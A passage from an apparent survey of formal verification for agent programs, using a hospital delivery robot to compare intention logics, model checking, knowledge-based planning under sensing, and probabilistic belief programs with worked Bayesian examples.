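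However, know-how in this sense is very rare. Singh observes that he knows how to drive to work, but he will get there only if his car doesn't break down and the bridge on his route doesn't collapse. He suggests considering only "normal" models, in which such things don't happen. Deciding which models are normal would require solving the qualification problem, which Singh leaves aside. He assumes that somebody has already built a reasonable model.

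### A published repair

Creel and colleagues knew of no earlier explicit answer to Singh within Cohen and Levesque's theory. In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin had reworked the theory in a simpler logic and identified conditions under which goals persist, but Creel and colleagues say the paper's definition of intention does not refer to actions.

The repair is to assume that agents don't procrastinate forever. Creel and colleagues also call this "no infinite deferral", although it differs from Rao and Georgeff's axiom of that name. Under this assumption, if an agent has p as a persistent goal and doesn't come to believe p impossible before dropping it, the agent will at some point *strongly intend* p. This means it is committed to bringing p about itself and believes that a particular sequence of its own actions, starting at that point, will do so. If this belief is true, p follows.

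For the robot, the belief would be that driving through the door and releasing the parcel will put the parcel in the ward. This belief is true only if the door is open, the parcel is in the gripper, and nothing interferes on the way. Competence now covers all the facts about the world that the procedure proofs required, which seems a more accurate account of what a delivery requires.

But adding an assumption to a logic doesn't remove any of its theorems. Creel and colleagues still forbid infinite persistence and don't change the definition of a persistent goal, so the theorem that Singh objected to remains provable. The logic still implies that the robot that wants a new wing will get one, though the robot must now believe at some point that it is about to build it.

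The new assumption has the same weakness as the old one. If nobody ever opens the ward door, a robot with true beliefs will never find a sequence of actions that it believes will work.

### Fast checking of the wrong model

To use a model checker, a designer also needs Singh's assumption that somebody has built a reasonable model. A model checker is a program that takes a formula and a description of all the states a system can be in, and works out whether the formula is true in that description. In *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems*, Rao and Georgeff (1993) applied model checking to agents embedded in a changing environment. They showed that checking takes linear time for one of their logics, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the input. For another, it takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some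 fixed power of that size. They reasonably found this encouraging for practical use, because logics of belief and intention can require a great deal of computation.

A small model of the delivery shows how such a check can work. It has three states:

- *Start*: the robot is in the corridor with the parcel. The next state is *arrived*.
- *Arrived*: the robot is in the ward with the parcel. The next state is *delivered*.
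- *Delivered*: the parcel is in the ward and the robot believes that it is. Nothing changes after this.

To check `inevitable ◇parcel_in_ward`, the program marks every state in which the parcel is in the ward. It then repeatedly marks any state whose next states are all marked, until no more can be marked. It marks *delivered*, then *arrived*, then *start*, so the formula is true at *start*.

Now add a fourth state for the faulty sensor:

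- *Misplaced*: the parcel is on the corridor floor, but the robot believes that it is in the ward and has dropped its intention. Nothing changes after this.

If *start* can lead to either *arrived* or *misplaced*, the program can't mark *start*, because it never marks *misplaced*. It therefore reports that the formula is false. The formula `inevitable ◇B(parcel_in_ward)` is true in both models, because the robot ends up with this belief in both *misplaced* and *delivered*.

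Both checks are quick, and each gives the correct answer for its model. The program has no access to the hospital, so it can't determine whether *misplaced* belongs in the model. A designer who has never seen the sensor react to a bed will probably leave that state out, and the check will then confirm that every parcel arrives.

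## Can a proof cover an agent that knows its information is incomplete?

Unlike a false belief, a missing one is something that the robot can notice and do something about. Suppose that everything the robot believes is true, although it may believe very little, and write `Know(p)` for a belief of this kind. The true-belief assumption is then built in:

`Know(p) → p`

This rules out the robot that sets off because it wrongly believes the door is open. But missing information can still leave the robot unable to carry out a provably correct plan.

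### Knowing what to do

*Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1980) starts with a locked safe. Dialling the combination opens it, but someone who doesn't know the combination can't open it, even if they can turn the dial. Planning programs of the time typically checked only whether an agent was physically able to do an action, so they would have wrongly counted anyone with working hands as able to open the safe.

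Moore proposed that to carry out a plan, an agent must know which action each description in it refers to. Anyone who can use a dial knows what to do when told to "dial 11L-22R-33L", but an agent told to "dial the combination" also has to know what the combination is. Moore preferred this general principle to making "knows the combination" a precondition of dialling. He thought that was too specific, since telephone calls would then need their own precondition about phone numbers, and pushing a block would need one about locations.

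His definition of when an agent can achieve a goal by a plan follows the structure of the plan:

- For a single action, the agent must know which action it is and know that doing it will bring about the goal.
- For a sequence, doing the first part must put the agent in a position to achieve the goal by the rest.
- For "if p then a else b", the agent must either know that p is true and be able to achieve the goal by a, or know that p is false and be able to achieve it by b.
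- For a loop, the rule for "if" applies to one pass at a time.

The agent doesn't have to know at the start what it will do later. For example, someone who doesn't know a safe's combination but has it on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling.

The condition on "if" is the one that ordinary program verification misses. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with an agent facing two doors, who knows that one hides a treasure and the other a monster, but not which is which. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" finishes and gets the treasure wherever it is, so by the usual standards the plan is totally correct. But the agent can't evaluate the test, so it can't use the plan. If one of the doors has a window, adding "look through the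 window" to the start of the plan makes it usable.

The classical rule overlooked this problem too, since its test `door_open?` read the door itself.

### What looking does

To prove anything about a plan with "look" in it, we need a precise account of what looking changes. Lespérance and colleagues use the situation calculus, a logic in which each action leads from one situation to the next. The term `do(a, s)` stands for the situation that results from doing a in s. They define knowledge by the situations the agent can't rule out, an idea that goes back to Moore's work on action. `K(s′, s)` means that an agent in situation s might, for all it knows, be in s′. The agent knows p in s if p is true in every such s′.

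Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque worked out how these possibilities change when the agent acts. With "sense door" as the only sensing action, their axiom covers any action a that is possible in s. Afterwards the agent can't rule out a situation s\* if, and only if, there is an s′ such that

- `K(s′, s)`, and a is possible in s′,
- `s* = do(a, s′)`, and
- if a is "sense door", the door is open in s′ exactly if it is open in s.

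Suppose the hospital robot knows that it is holding the parcel and has no information about the door. It then has two possibilities, one with the door open and one with it shut. If it drives down the corridor, both possibilities move on by one action, and all it has learned is that it has driven. If it looks at the door and the door is open, the possibility with the shut door drops out. The door is open in everything that remains, so the robot knows that it is open. If the door had been shut, the other possibility would have dropped out. Before looking, we can't say which of the two the robot will come to know, but we can say that afterwards

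`Know(door_open) ∨ Know(¬door_open)`

The usual abbreviation for this is `KWhether(door_open)`.

The axiom also keeps knowledge true. If the actual situation is among the agent's possibilities before an action, it is among them afterwards, which follows from letting s′ be s. A robot that starts without false beliefs therefore never acquires any, by the same kind of induction that Rosenschein and Kaelbling used for their stored values. This result depends on two assumptions built into the axiom, that the sensor reports the real state of the door and that nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. It also depends on the robot having no false beliefs at the start, which Lespérance and colleagues don't assume. They require only that the agent knows what it knows and what it doesn't, so their agent could be wrong from the beginning.

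An observation can also rule out possibilities indirectly. In one of Moore's examples, an agent dips litmus paper into a solution and looks at the colour. The paper is red in every possibility where the solution is acid and blue in every possibility where it is alkaline. When the agent sees red, it can rule out the alkaline possibilities, so it knows that the solution is acid. The description of "look" mentions only the colour of the paper. Moore could have added a rule that litmus paper reveals acidity, but then every test would need its own handwritten rule, and the system could never infer that an action can serve as a test.

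### The repaired rule

We can now repair the verification rule for a choice between two bodies. Let `C` describe what is true when the robot makes its test. One has to prove three things:

1. `C → KWhether(app)`
2. `C ∧ app → [body₁]goal`
3. `C ∧ ¬app → [body₂]goal`

and may then conclude

`C → [if Know(app) then body₁ else body₂]goal`

If the robot passes the test, it knows `app`, so `app` is true and line 2 applies. If it doesn't pass, then by line 1 it must know `¬app`, so `app` is false and line 3 applies.

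The robot takes the "else" branch because something is missing from its knowledge. Under the closed-world assumption, doing this led it to drive into the beds in the corridor. Here it is safe because of line 1, which somebody has to prove. Usually a sensing action just before the test makes line 1 true. In effect, the designer can use the closed-world assumption for one condition at one moment, after proving that the robot's information about that condition is complete.

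A plan with several tests needs the same three proofs at each test, so every path through the plan must end with the goal achieved. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, included this requirement in his definition of a plan as a program that the robot would know at the outset to lead to the goal. According to Lespérance and colleagues, his plan language allows a branch only on the result of the sensing action immediately before it, so a robot can follow any plan in the language without reasoning about the world or remembering sensor readings. A later paper proved that programs of this kind can achieve any effectively achievable goal, although the restriction seems severe.

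Levesque also analysed variants of a small plan with missing or redundant sensing. Without the look through the window, the treasure plan isn't a plan in his sense, even though the agent would reach the treasure if it happened to take the right branch. It is still a plan if the agent looks twice, but it takes longer.

### By the door or by the lift

Suppose the hospital also has a lift that opens inside the ward. The robot's new plan is to sense the door, drive through if it is open, take the lift if it isn't, and then release the parcel. The proof needs these premises:

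1. The sensor is correct, and looking doesn't disturb the parcel: `holding_parcel → [sense door](holding_parcel ∧ KWhether(door_open))`
2. The door stays as sensed, which is the persistence premise from before: `holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [wait](holding_parcel ∧ door_open)`
3. Driving works: `holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through](holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward)`
4. The lift works: `holding_parcel → [take the lift](holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward)`
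5. Releasing works: `holding_parcel ∧ robot_in_ward → [release]parcel_in_ward`

Assume the robot is holding the parcel. By premise 1, after sensing, the robot is still holding the parcel and knows whether the door is open. There are two cases.

*The door is open.* The robot knows this, so it chooses to drive through. By premise 2 the door is still open when the robot gets there, and by premise 3 the robot ends up in the ward with the parcel.

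If the door is shut, the robot can't know that it is open, since nobody can know a falsehood, so it takes the lift. By premise 4, it ends up in the ward with the parcel.

In both cases premise 5 applies, and so

`holding_parcel → [sense door; (if Know(door_open) then (wait; drive through) else take the lift); release]parcel_in_ward`

The hospital no longer has to guarantee anything about whether the door is open at the start. The formula now guarantees a delivery even if the door is shut, where previously there would have been none. Termination still needs its own proof, but since the plan has no loop, it is enough to show that each action finishes.

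The two branches don't depend on the premises equally. The delivery may fail if somebody shuts the door just after the robot has seen it open, but if somebody opens it just after the robot has seen it shut, the robot still arrives by the lift. The lift branch works whether or not the door is shut, so this plan would still work if the robot looked and learned nothing. The robot could even take the lift every time without looking, and it would lose only time. In the treasure plan, each door is wrong in one of the two cases, so the agent does need to know which case it is in.

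Premise 1 also excludes a sensor that sometimes reports a shut door as open. Noisy sensing of that kind needs other methods.

### Who has to know that the plan works?

This proof requires that the lift works and that the designer has a reason to believe it does, but the robot itself need not know. Moore's and Levesque's definitions require more, because the agent must know that its actions will bring about the goal.

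Lespérance and colleagues separate these requirements. On their definition, an agent can execute a program if the program finishes and, at every step, the agent knows either that it has finished or which action comes next. An agent may be able to execute a program without knowing that it can. Suppose a program senses whether p is true, then stops if p is true and does nothing forever if p is false. If p is true, the agent can execute the program. But until it senses p, it doesn't know whether the program will finish.

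They also distinguish a dumb executor, which makes any free choice arbitrarily, from a smart one, which looks ahead. Suppose the instruction is to look through the window and then go through some door to reach the treasure. A smart executor will use what it saw to pick the right door, while a dumb one may pick the door that leads to the monster. A dumb executor is therefore guaranteed to succeed only if every available choice works. A BDI interpreter that runs any procedure that passes its test is much like a dumb executor, which is why every procedure for a subgoal needed its own proof.

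The advantage of dumb execution, though, is that one agent can work out a plan, check that another could execute it blindly, and hand it over. The second agent doesn't have to understand why the plan works. This describes the designer and the robot fairly well, and a hospital that wants to know whether its parcels will arrive has no obvious reason to ask for more. It may need more if the robot has to find its own plan, because nobody else has checked that plan.

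An agent may also need sensing to tell when it has achieved its goal, rather than to choose a branch. Lespérance and colleagues describe an agent that wants to cut down a tree. The tree will fall after some finite number of chops, but the agent doesn't know how many. If it can sense whether the tree is down, it can achieve its goal by alternately looking and chopping. If it can't, it would never know when to stop, so by their definition it can't achieve the goal, even though enough chopping would fell the tree.

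Lespérance and colleagues define an agent as able to achieve a goal if there is a single strategy that it can follow at each step and that it knows will end in success. They show that a natural alternative, which builds up ability in steps, wrongly makes the tree impossible to fell. Under that alternative, the agent can achieve what it already knows to be true, then whatever it can bring into that state by one known action, and so on. Some number of chops is always enough to fell the tree, but there is no number that the agent knows to be enough, so the steps never reach the starting point.

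A plan can also fail in the opposite way, by being easy to follow but not reaching the goal. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016) describes an agent without memory that searches a grid with obstacles for a missing person. The agent always goes to the farthest point it can see and reach. It always has enough information to apply this rule, though it may have to break ties. In one three-by-three grid, it goes from one corner to another, finds that the farthest point is now the corner it came from, and goes back and forth forever without seeing the person.

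So a designer needs to prove both that the agent will always know its next step and that those steps lead to the goal.

### Proofs from a list of known facts

Reasoning about every possibility takes a lot of computation. If the robot doesn't know 20 independent facts, it has over a million possible situations to consider. It takes less computation to store only which facts the agent knows to be true and which it knows to be false, and to treat the rest as unknown. Tran Cao Son and Chitta Baral called one version of this approach the 0-approximation. *Proof System for Plan Verification under 0-Approximation Semantics* (Zhao and Shen, 2018) gives a set of Hoare-style proof rules for it.

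After an ordinary action, the agent knows a fact in two cases. Either the action produces the fact under conditions the agent knows to be true, or the agent already knew the fact and no effect the action might have had would have changed it. After a sensing action, the agent also knows the value of whatever it sensed.

The triple `{X} c {Y}` now means that an agent that knows the facts in X can carry out the plan c and will know the facts in Y afterwards. An action is available only if the agent knows that its conditions are met, and a conditional counts as a failure if the agent doesn't know that any of its branch conditions is true. A proof of the triple therefore shows that the plan is usable as well as correct. The system keeps Hoare's rule of composition and adds a rule for sensing. For an action that senses p, when the agent doesn't yet know p either way, the rule is

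`from {X, p} c {Y} and {X, ¬p} c {Y}, conclude {X} sense p; c {Y}`

This is the proof by cases from the delivery, as a single rule.

Zhao and Shen's example is a bomb with an alarm. Defusing the bomb is safe if the alarm is off and makes it explode if the alarm is on. A switch turns the alarm off if it is on, and on if it is off. The agent knows that the bomb is neither disarmed nor exploded, but it doesn't know about the alarm. The plan is to check the alarm, flip the switch if the alarm is on, and then defuse the bomb. The derivation goes like this:

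1. If the agent knows that the alarm is on, it flips the switch and then knows that the alarm is off. This follows from the description of the switch.
2. If it knows that the alarm is off, it does nothing and still knows that the alarm is off.
3. By the rule for sensing, after checking and perhaps flipping the switch, it knows that the alarm is off: `{¬disarmed, ¬exploded} check; flip if on {¬disarmed, ¬exploded, alarm_off}`
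4. By the description of defusing, `{¬disarmed, ¬exploded, alarm_off} defuse {disarmed, ¬exploded, alarm_off}`
5. By composition, the whole plan ends with the bomb disarmed and not exploded.

No plan works without the check, because defusing straight away is fatal if the alarm is on, and flipping the switch first is fatal if the alarm is already off.

Zhao and Shen prove that their system is sound (every triple it derives is true under the 0-approximation) and complete (it can derive every triple that is true under the 0-approximation). If the agent's list of facts is true to begin with and the actions are described correctly, the approximation never adds a false fact to the list, so soundness carries over to the world. Completeness doesn't, because the approximation can leave out facts that are true in every possibility.

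For example, suppose the robot has a bumper and can push the ward door open if it is shut. The designer writes two lines about the action "drive in":

- It causes `robot_in_ward` if `door_open`.
- It causes `robot_in_ward` if `¬door_open`.

The robot will end up in the ward either way. But if it doesn't know the state of the door, neither condition is known to be true, so the 0-approximation doesn't let it conclude that it has arrived. A designer could make the proof work by having the robot look at the door first. The sensing rule would then split the proof into two cases, both of which succeed, even though the robot does the same thing whatever it sees.

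A stronger version, the 1-approximation, considers every way of filling in the unknown facts before each ordinary action and keeps the results they all share. It handles the bumper example without an unnecessary look at the door. Zhao and Shen show how to adapt their rules to it, but note that checking whether a rule applies is then probably intractable.

Even the 1-approximation fails on the litmus test. When the agent dips the paper into a solution of unknown acidity, the paper may turn red or blue, so its colour is unknown too. The agent knows that the colour depends on the acidity, but a list of separate facts can't record that link. When the agent looks and sees red, it adds "the paper is red" to the list and learns nothing about the solution. The designer would have to declare that looking at the paper determines the acidity, which is the kind of ready-made rule that Moore wanted to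 avoid.

Zhao and Shen cite a result that deciding whether a plan of reasonable length exists is PSPACE-complete when one considers all the possibilities. Under the 0-approximation and some further restrictions, the problem is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier but still hard. Zhao and Shen suggest that an agent could use its idle time to prove short triples and store them, then join them by composition when it needs a longer plan.

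Joining proofs like this relies on monotonicity, which means that a plan that works for an agent that knows certain facts also works for one that knows those facts and more. The second half of a plan can therefore start from a longer list of known facts than its proof required. Monotonicity holds because these plans can branch on what the agent knows but never on what it doesn't know.

### Programs that test for ignorance

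That is a serious restriction, since a sensible robot looks at the door only if it doesn't already know whether the door is open. In *Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs over Description Logic Actions*, Zarrieß and Claßen study programs that can test what the agent knows. These programs belong to the Golog family of agent control languages, which is based on the situation calculus. The agent's initial information comes from a knowledge base written in a description logic, which can express statements such as "every fault is either critical or uncritical".

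Their example is a factory robot that checks a gear before turning it on. Until the robot knows that the gear has none of the faults it can name, it repeatedly picks one it is unsure about, senses whether the gear has that fault, and repairs the gear if it does. It then turns the gear on, senses whether the gear is running, and raises an alarm if not.

The gear turns on only if it has no critical fault. If the robot has dealt with every fault it can name and the gear still won't turn on, it can infer that there is a critical fault it can't name. The gear serves the same purpose here as the paper in the litmus test, and the inference works because Zarrieß and Claßen keep the full set of possibilities. One can verify that whenever the gear starts with a critical fault that the robot can't name, the robot eventually knows that the gear has one.

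Tests for ignorance do give up monotonicity. Suppose that "blocked" is the only fault the robot can name, and that it is told at the start that the gear is blocked. The loop begins because the robot doesn't know that the gear is free of nameable faults. But the next line lets it pick only a fault whose presence is uncertain, and there isn't one. The program fails and leaves the gear blocked, although the robot would have repaired it without being told. In the paper's example, the robot doesn't start with this information. A verifier could find the problem by checking whether the program ever performs the special action that marks its failure.

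Zarrieß and Claßen prove that the problem of checking such properties is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and property. This is true even if no action provides any information and every effect is unconditional, so incomplete knowledge isn't the cause. The problem is undecidable because the instruction to pick an object can range over infinitely many objects. This lets a program simulate any computer, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a computer will halt.

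The problem becomes decidable if the program may pick only objects about which the agent knows something specific, such as that the object is a fault. At any moment the agent has such knowledge about only finitely many objects, all of which have names in the program or the knowledge base. One can then sort the infinitely many possible worlds into finitely many types, so that worlds of the same type agree on everything relevant, and run an ordinary model checker on the types.

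The repair robot can therefore know that the gear has some unidentified fault and raise an alarm, but it can't pick out that fault and repair it. That seems an acceptable loss, since a robot would hardly know how to repair a fault it can't identify. Zarrieß and Claßen report that relaxing any part of the restriction makes the problem undecidable again, so the restriction is about as loose as it can be.

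The problem is decidable, but their algorithm can be slow. It may need memory that is doubly exponential in the size of the input, and the number of states it considers can be triply exponential. They leave open whether a better algorithm exists. Working out what is true after one fixed sequence of actions is easier, though still exponential in the worst case.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, get decidability from a different restriction. They limit how many facts of each kind can be true at once, but not how many objects can appear over time. In their example, a robot moves items around a warehouse with a fixed number of storage places and one shipping dock. Each place holds one item, so the number of items present is limited even if deliveries go on forever. Under this restriction, checking a large class of properties takes exponential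 time in the worst case, and it is still possible when the description of the initial situation is incomplete.

A hospital robot fits this description, since it can carry only a limited number of parcels and the building has a limited number of doors. However, the incomplete information in this theory is the designer's, and the programs can't test what the robot knows. The same three researchers had obtained a related result for theories with knowledge in 2013, but Zarrieß and Claßen point out that it didn't cover Golog programs.

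## What can be proved when beliefs may be wrong?

The proof for the delivery by door or lift assumed that the sensor is never wrong. If the sensor sometimes reads "open" in front of a shut door, the robot will sometimes drive at a shut door, so nobody can prove that *deliver* succeeds whenever the robot chooses it. The hospital can still prove a weaker theorem, that the parcel arrives with probability at least p, given a model of how often the door is open, how often the sensor is wrong and how often driving fails.

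### A delivery in numbers

Suppose the ward door is open 80% of the times the robot looks at it. The sensor reads "open" with probability 0.95 if the door is open and 0.10 if it is shut. The robot is holding the parcel and sets off only after an "open" reading. Once it sets off, the delivery succeeds 98% of the time if the door is open and always fails if it is shut.

Out of 1,000 looks, the door is open 800 times, and the sensor reads "open" in 760 of those cases. The door is shut 200 times, and the sensor reads "open" in 20 of those. So the robot sets off 780 times and is right about the door 760 times:

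`P(door_open | "open" reading) = 760 / 780 ≈ 0.974`

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence. Multiplying by 0.98 gives a probability of about 0.955 that the parcel arrives.

When the premise `B(door_open) → door_open` had to hold in every case, a single false reading was enough to refute it. Now the proof can use the fact that it holds in 97.4% of the cases where the robot has the belief. The 98% figure likewise replaces the assumption that persistence and the action model always hold. The designer no longer has to list every wet floor and stuck gripper, only to estimate how often such problems occur. That makes the qualification problem much more manageable, although the estimate presumably has to come from past deliveries, and future deliveries have to resemble them.

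The 0.955 applies only to deliveries on which the robot sets off. Of the 1,000 looks, about 745 end with the parcel in the ward. In 220 cases the robot stays where it is, although the door is open in 40 of them. A hospital quoted "95.5%" should ask whether that covers all deliveries or only those the robot attempts.

The result also depends on how often the door is open in the first place. If that is only half the time, the sensor reads "open" in 475 of 500 cases with an open door and 50 of 500 with a shut one. The robot is then right about the door with probability 475/525, or about 0.905, and the parcel arrives with probability about 0.887. The robot, its sensor and its program are the same as before. Writing x for the prior probability that the door is open, we have

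`P(success | "open" reading) = 0.98 × 0.95x / (0.95x + 0.10(1 − x))`

The success probability rises with x, so a designer who knows only that x is at least 0.5 can still prove success with probability at least 0.886. To guarantee 0.95, the designer must show that x is at least 0.77, which is a claim about the ward's habits, not the program.

### A box with a number in it

*Agents, Actions and Goals in Dynamic Environments* (Novák and Jamroga, 2011) adds a minimum probability to the box operator of dynamic logic. The formula `[τ]ζ φ` means that the program τ fulfils the goal φ with probability at least ζ. A goal may be to make p true at some point (`◇p`) or to keep it true throughout (`□p`).

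They describe the environment as a Markov decision process, with states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state after each action. They judge a program by its worst starting state, the one from which it is least likely to succeed. An environment is ideal for a program and a goal if the program succeeds with probability 1 from every state. It is manageable if some probability of success above zero is guaranteed from every state, and hopeless if the probability from the worst state is zero. For a robot that has to follow a fixed path, they suggest that the outdoors may be manageable, while a crowded place could be hopeless because people keep getting in the way.

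By this standard the hospital is hopeless for the body of *deliver*, because a run that starts in front of a shut door never succeeds. Novák and Jamroga give a second definition of "hopeless", which they call equivalent, but it requires the probability of success to be zero from every state. The hospital doesn't meet this second definition, because a run that starts with the door open usually succeeds.

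The worst-case measure has the advantage that nobody needs to know how often the door is open. A designer can make it informative by restoring the precondition:

`holding_parcel ∧ door_open → [drive through; release]0.98 ◇parcel_in_ward`

Joining two programs can make success less certain, whereas joining two correct triples in Hoare's logic loses no certainty. If a robot gets through each door on a route with an independent probability of 0.98, it gets through five doors with probability 0.904 and six with probability 0.886. A hospital that requires at least 0.9 can therefore allow at most five doors. Novák and Jamroga call such a limit a planning horizon and leave its study to later work. They prove that joining two programs lowers the certainty of success, provided that neither is sure to succeed and the first doesn't already achieve the second's goal just as reliably.

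They conclude that `□p` is an undesirable goal in a dynamic environment, because the longer the agent runs, the less likely it is to have kept p true throughout. For `◇p`, they prove that repeating a program never lowers the certainty, and they conjecture that it raises it. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least ζ from whatever state the last one left behind, the probability that k attempts all fail is at most (1 − ζ)ᵏ. But if the door may stay shut forever, ζ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee of success, however often the robot tries.

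Even when ζ is positive, trying forever succeeds with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than succeeding on every run. A coin could land tails forever, although this has probability zero. Novák and Jamroga claim that `[τ]1 φ` and the ordinary box coincide, which is true for programs with a limited number of steps but not for endless repetition.

Their framework can also help explain why a program performs badly. One idealises the environment by removing every outcome in which an action fails to have its specified effect and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The *impact* of action failures is the program's success probability in this idealised environment minus its probability in the real one. With the door open, *deliver* succeeds with probability 1 in the idealised hospital and 0.98 in the real one, so the impact is 0.02. A faulty program that releases the parcel in the corridor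 and then drives through the door has a success probability of zero in both, so the impact is zero and more reliable actions wouldn't help.

However, Novák and Jamroga assume that the agent always recognises the current state exactly. Their robot can fail to get through a door, but it always knows whether the door is open.

### Programs that test how sure the robot is

Belle and Levesque (2015), in *ALLEGRO*, adapted the agent language Golog for robots whose sensors and motors are noisy. Programs in their language, which later work calls belief programs, can test how strongly the agent believes something. Write `B(p)` from here on for a degree of belief between 0 and 1, instead of a plain yes or no. The hospital robot could then run

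`(while B(door_open) < 0.99 do look); drive through; release`

Belle and Levesque implemented the language and tested it in experiments. It allows both discrete uncertainty, such as whether a door is open, and continuous uncertainty, such as how far away something is. *Probabilistic Planning by Probabilistic Programming* (2018) explains that one can also check a program when it finishes against criteria stated in probabilities or expected values.

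A noisy movement can be written as an action with two arguments. In `move(x, y)`, x is the distance the robot intends to cover and y is the distance it actually covers. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque formalised degrees of belief in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. They had the robot run a small program that means "move(x, y) for some y", so the robot doesn't control y. In *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018), Belle and Levesque predict the results of actions more simply. Each particular `move(x, y)` has exactly one result, and the uncertainty is in the robot's beliefs about which result it got.

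With the prior of 0.8, the robot at the ward door has a degree of belief of 0.974 after one "open" reading. This is below 0.99, so the robot looks again. A second "open" reading raises its belief to 0.997, and it sets off with a success probability of about 0.977.

This assumes that the two readings are independent, given the state of the door. Suppose instead that the camera is slow and, half the time, the second look just returns the old picture. Under Bayes' rule, what matters is how much likelier a reading is with the door open than with the door shut. For the first "open" reading the ratio is 0.95 to 0.10, or 9.5. For the second, the old picture is bound to read "open" again, so the probabilities are

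- door open: `0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975`
- door shut: `0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55`

and the ratio is only about 1.8. If the camera *always* returns the old picture, the ratio is 1 and the second look is worthless.

| The second look | Door open after two "open" readings | Delivery succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Always a new picture | 0.997 | 0.977 |
| The old picture half the time | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| Always the old picture | 0.974 | 0.955 |

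If the robot's program treats the readings as independent, it will calculate 0.997 in all three cases and the robot will set off. With the slow camera, its belief should stay below 0.99 and it should keep looking. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to the wrong description of its camera. Verifying a belief program therefore requires two descriptions of the sensor, one of how it works and one of how the program assumes it works.

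### A robot that is certain and wrong

Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, provide a logic that can express both. In their example, a robot moves along a line and looks for coffee, which is at position 2. The robot is at position 0, but it thinks it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. When it tries to move one step east, it moves half the time and stays put otherwise, and it can't feel whether it moved.

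The coffee sensor gives a positive reading with probability 0.8 at position 2, with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and never anywhere else. But the robot believes the sensor is perfect. It is programmed to use the sensor until it is confident enough about its position, then move one step east, and to repeat this until it is certain it is at position 2.

Liu and Lakemeyer ask how likely the robot is to become certain within two steps. After moving, it assigns probability 1/4 to being at 0, 1/2 to being at 1 and 1/4 to being at 2. It then uses its sensor. If the reading is positive, the robot rules out 0 and 1, because a perfect sensor would not give a positive reading there, and becomes certain that it has reached the coffee.

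In reality a robot that starts at 0 can't be at 2 after one move. It is at 1 with probability 0.5, and there the sensor gives a false positive with probability 0.1. The robot is therefore certain within two steps with probability

`0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05`

and in every one of these cases it is wrong. The program then stops, one step short of the coffee.

Liu and Lakemeyer state the properties that they check in a variant of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a standard language for such claims. With F for "eventually", two of them are:

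- `P≥0.05 [F≤2 B(h = 2) = 1]`: with probability at least 0.05, the robot is certain within two steps that its position h is 2.
- `P=1 [F B(h = 2) = 1]`: with probability 1, the robot is certain of this sooner or later.

The language also has "next" and "until", but its basic formulas may refer only to the robot's beliefs, so it can't express that the robot *is* at position 2, just as GOAL couldn't express that the parcel is in the ward. This limit seems easier to remove than GOAL's, because the underlying logic has the formula `h = 2` and separates the actual world from the robot's beliefs. With that formula in the property language, one could also prove that the probability of actually reaching the coffee within two steps is zero.

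### "Within twenty steps" and "eventually"

Under Liu and Lakemeyer's definition, a belief program has a property if the property holds in every world that fits the designer's description, however the robot makes the program's free choices, as long as it bases them only on its beliefs. No algorithm can check this for all programs and properties.

The proof uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and read sequences of letters. Each letter moves the automaton to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold, whether some sequence of letters brings the automaton to an accepting state with at least the threshold probability. Liu and Lakemeyer turn each letter into an action and write a program that keeps choosing letters until the robot's degree of belief that the state is accepting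 reaches the threshold. The robot never sees the state, so its degree of belief always equals the automaton's probability of being in an accepting state. An algorithm that could decide whether the program can ever reach the threshold would therefore also decide the automaton problem, so no such algorithm exists.

In this construction, the effect of each action is fixed, but its probability depends on the current state. Liu and Lakemeyer show that the problem is still undecidable when the probabilities are fixed and the effects depend on the state. That version excludes sensing, since a sensor is useful only if its readings depend on the state. They leave open the case where neither depends on the state, but suspect that such programs can imitate only some of the automata.

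The problem becomes decidable if the property sets a limit k on the number of steps and doesn't put one probability claim inside another. Within k steps the robot can carry out only finitely many sequences of actions. There may still be infinitely many starting situations, but one can sort them into finitely many types, as Zarrieß and Claßen did for their repair robot. Each type gives a finite model in which the robot can't see the state directly, and existing programs such as PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can then check the property on that model.

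The formal version of the coffee example specifies only that the robot starts at 0 or west of it. This gives three types of starting position: 0, −1, and further west. From −1 or further west, the robot can't get close enough in one move to set off the sensor, so the probability that it becomes certain within two steps is zero. The program has the property only if the property holds from every possible start, so the program doesn't have it.

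The restriction to a fixed number of steps matters little for the hospital. A guarantee of delivery "within twenty steps with probability at least 0.95" is closer to what a ward needs than a guarantee of delivery "eventually", which could be met after the patient has gone home.

### Evidence for a pipeline

Belief programs descend from Golog, not from BDI languages. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) brings uncertain beliefs to CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a BDI language whose procedures are much like the hospital robot's. For each basic belief, the agent stores two whole numbers that measure the evidence for and against it. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger and the opposite belief if the second is larger. If they are equal, it holds neither, so "unknown" remains distinct from "false".

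The agent adds new evidence to the evidence it already has. This has some justification, because Bayes' rule also amounts to addition if the readings are independent and evidence is measured by the logarithm of the ratio used above. But an agent that adds evidence this way will count an old picture from a slow camera as new evidence.

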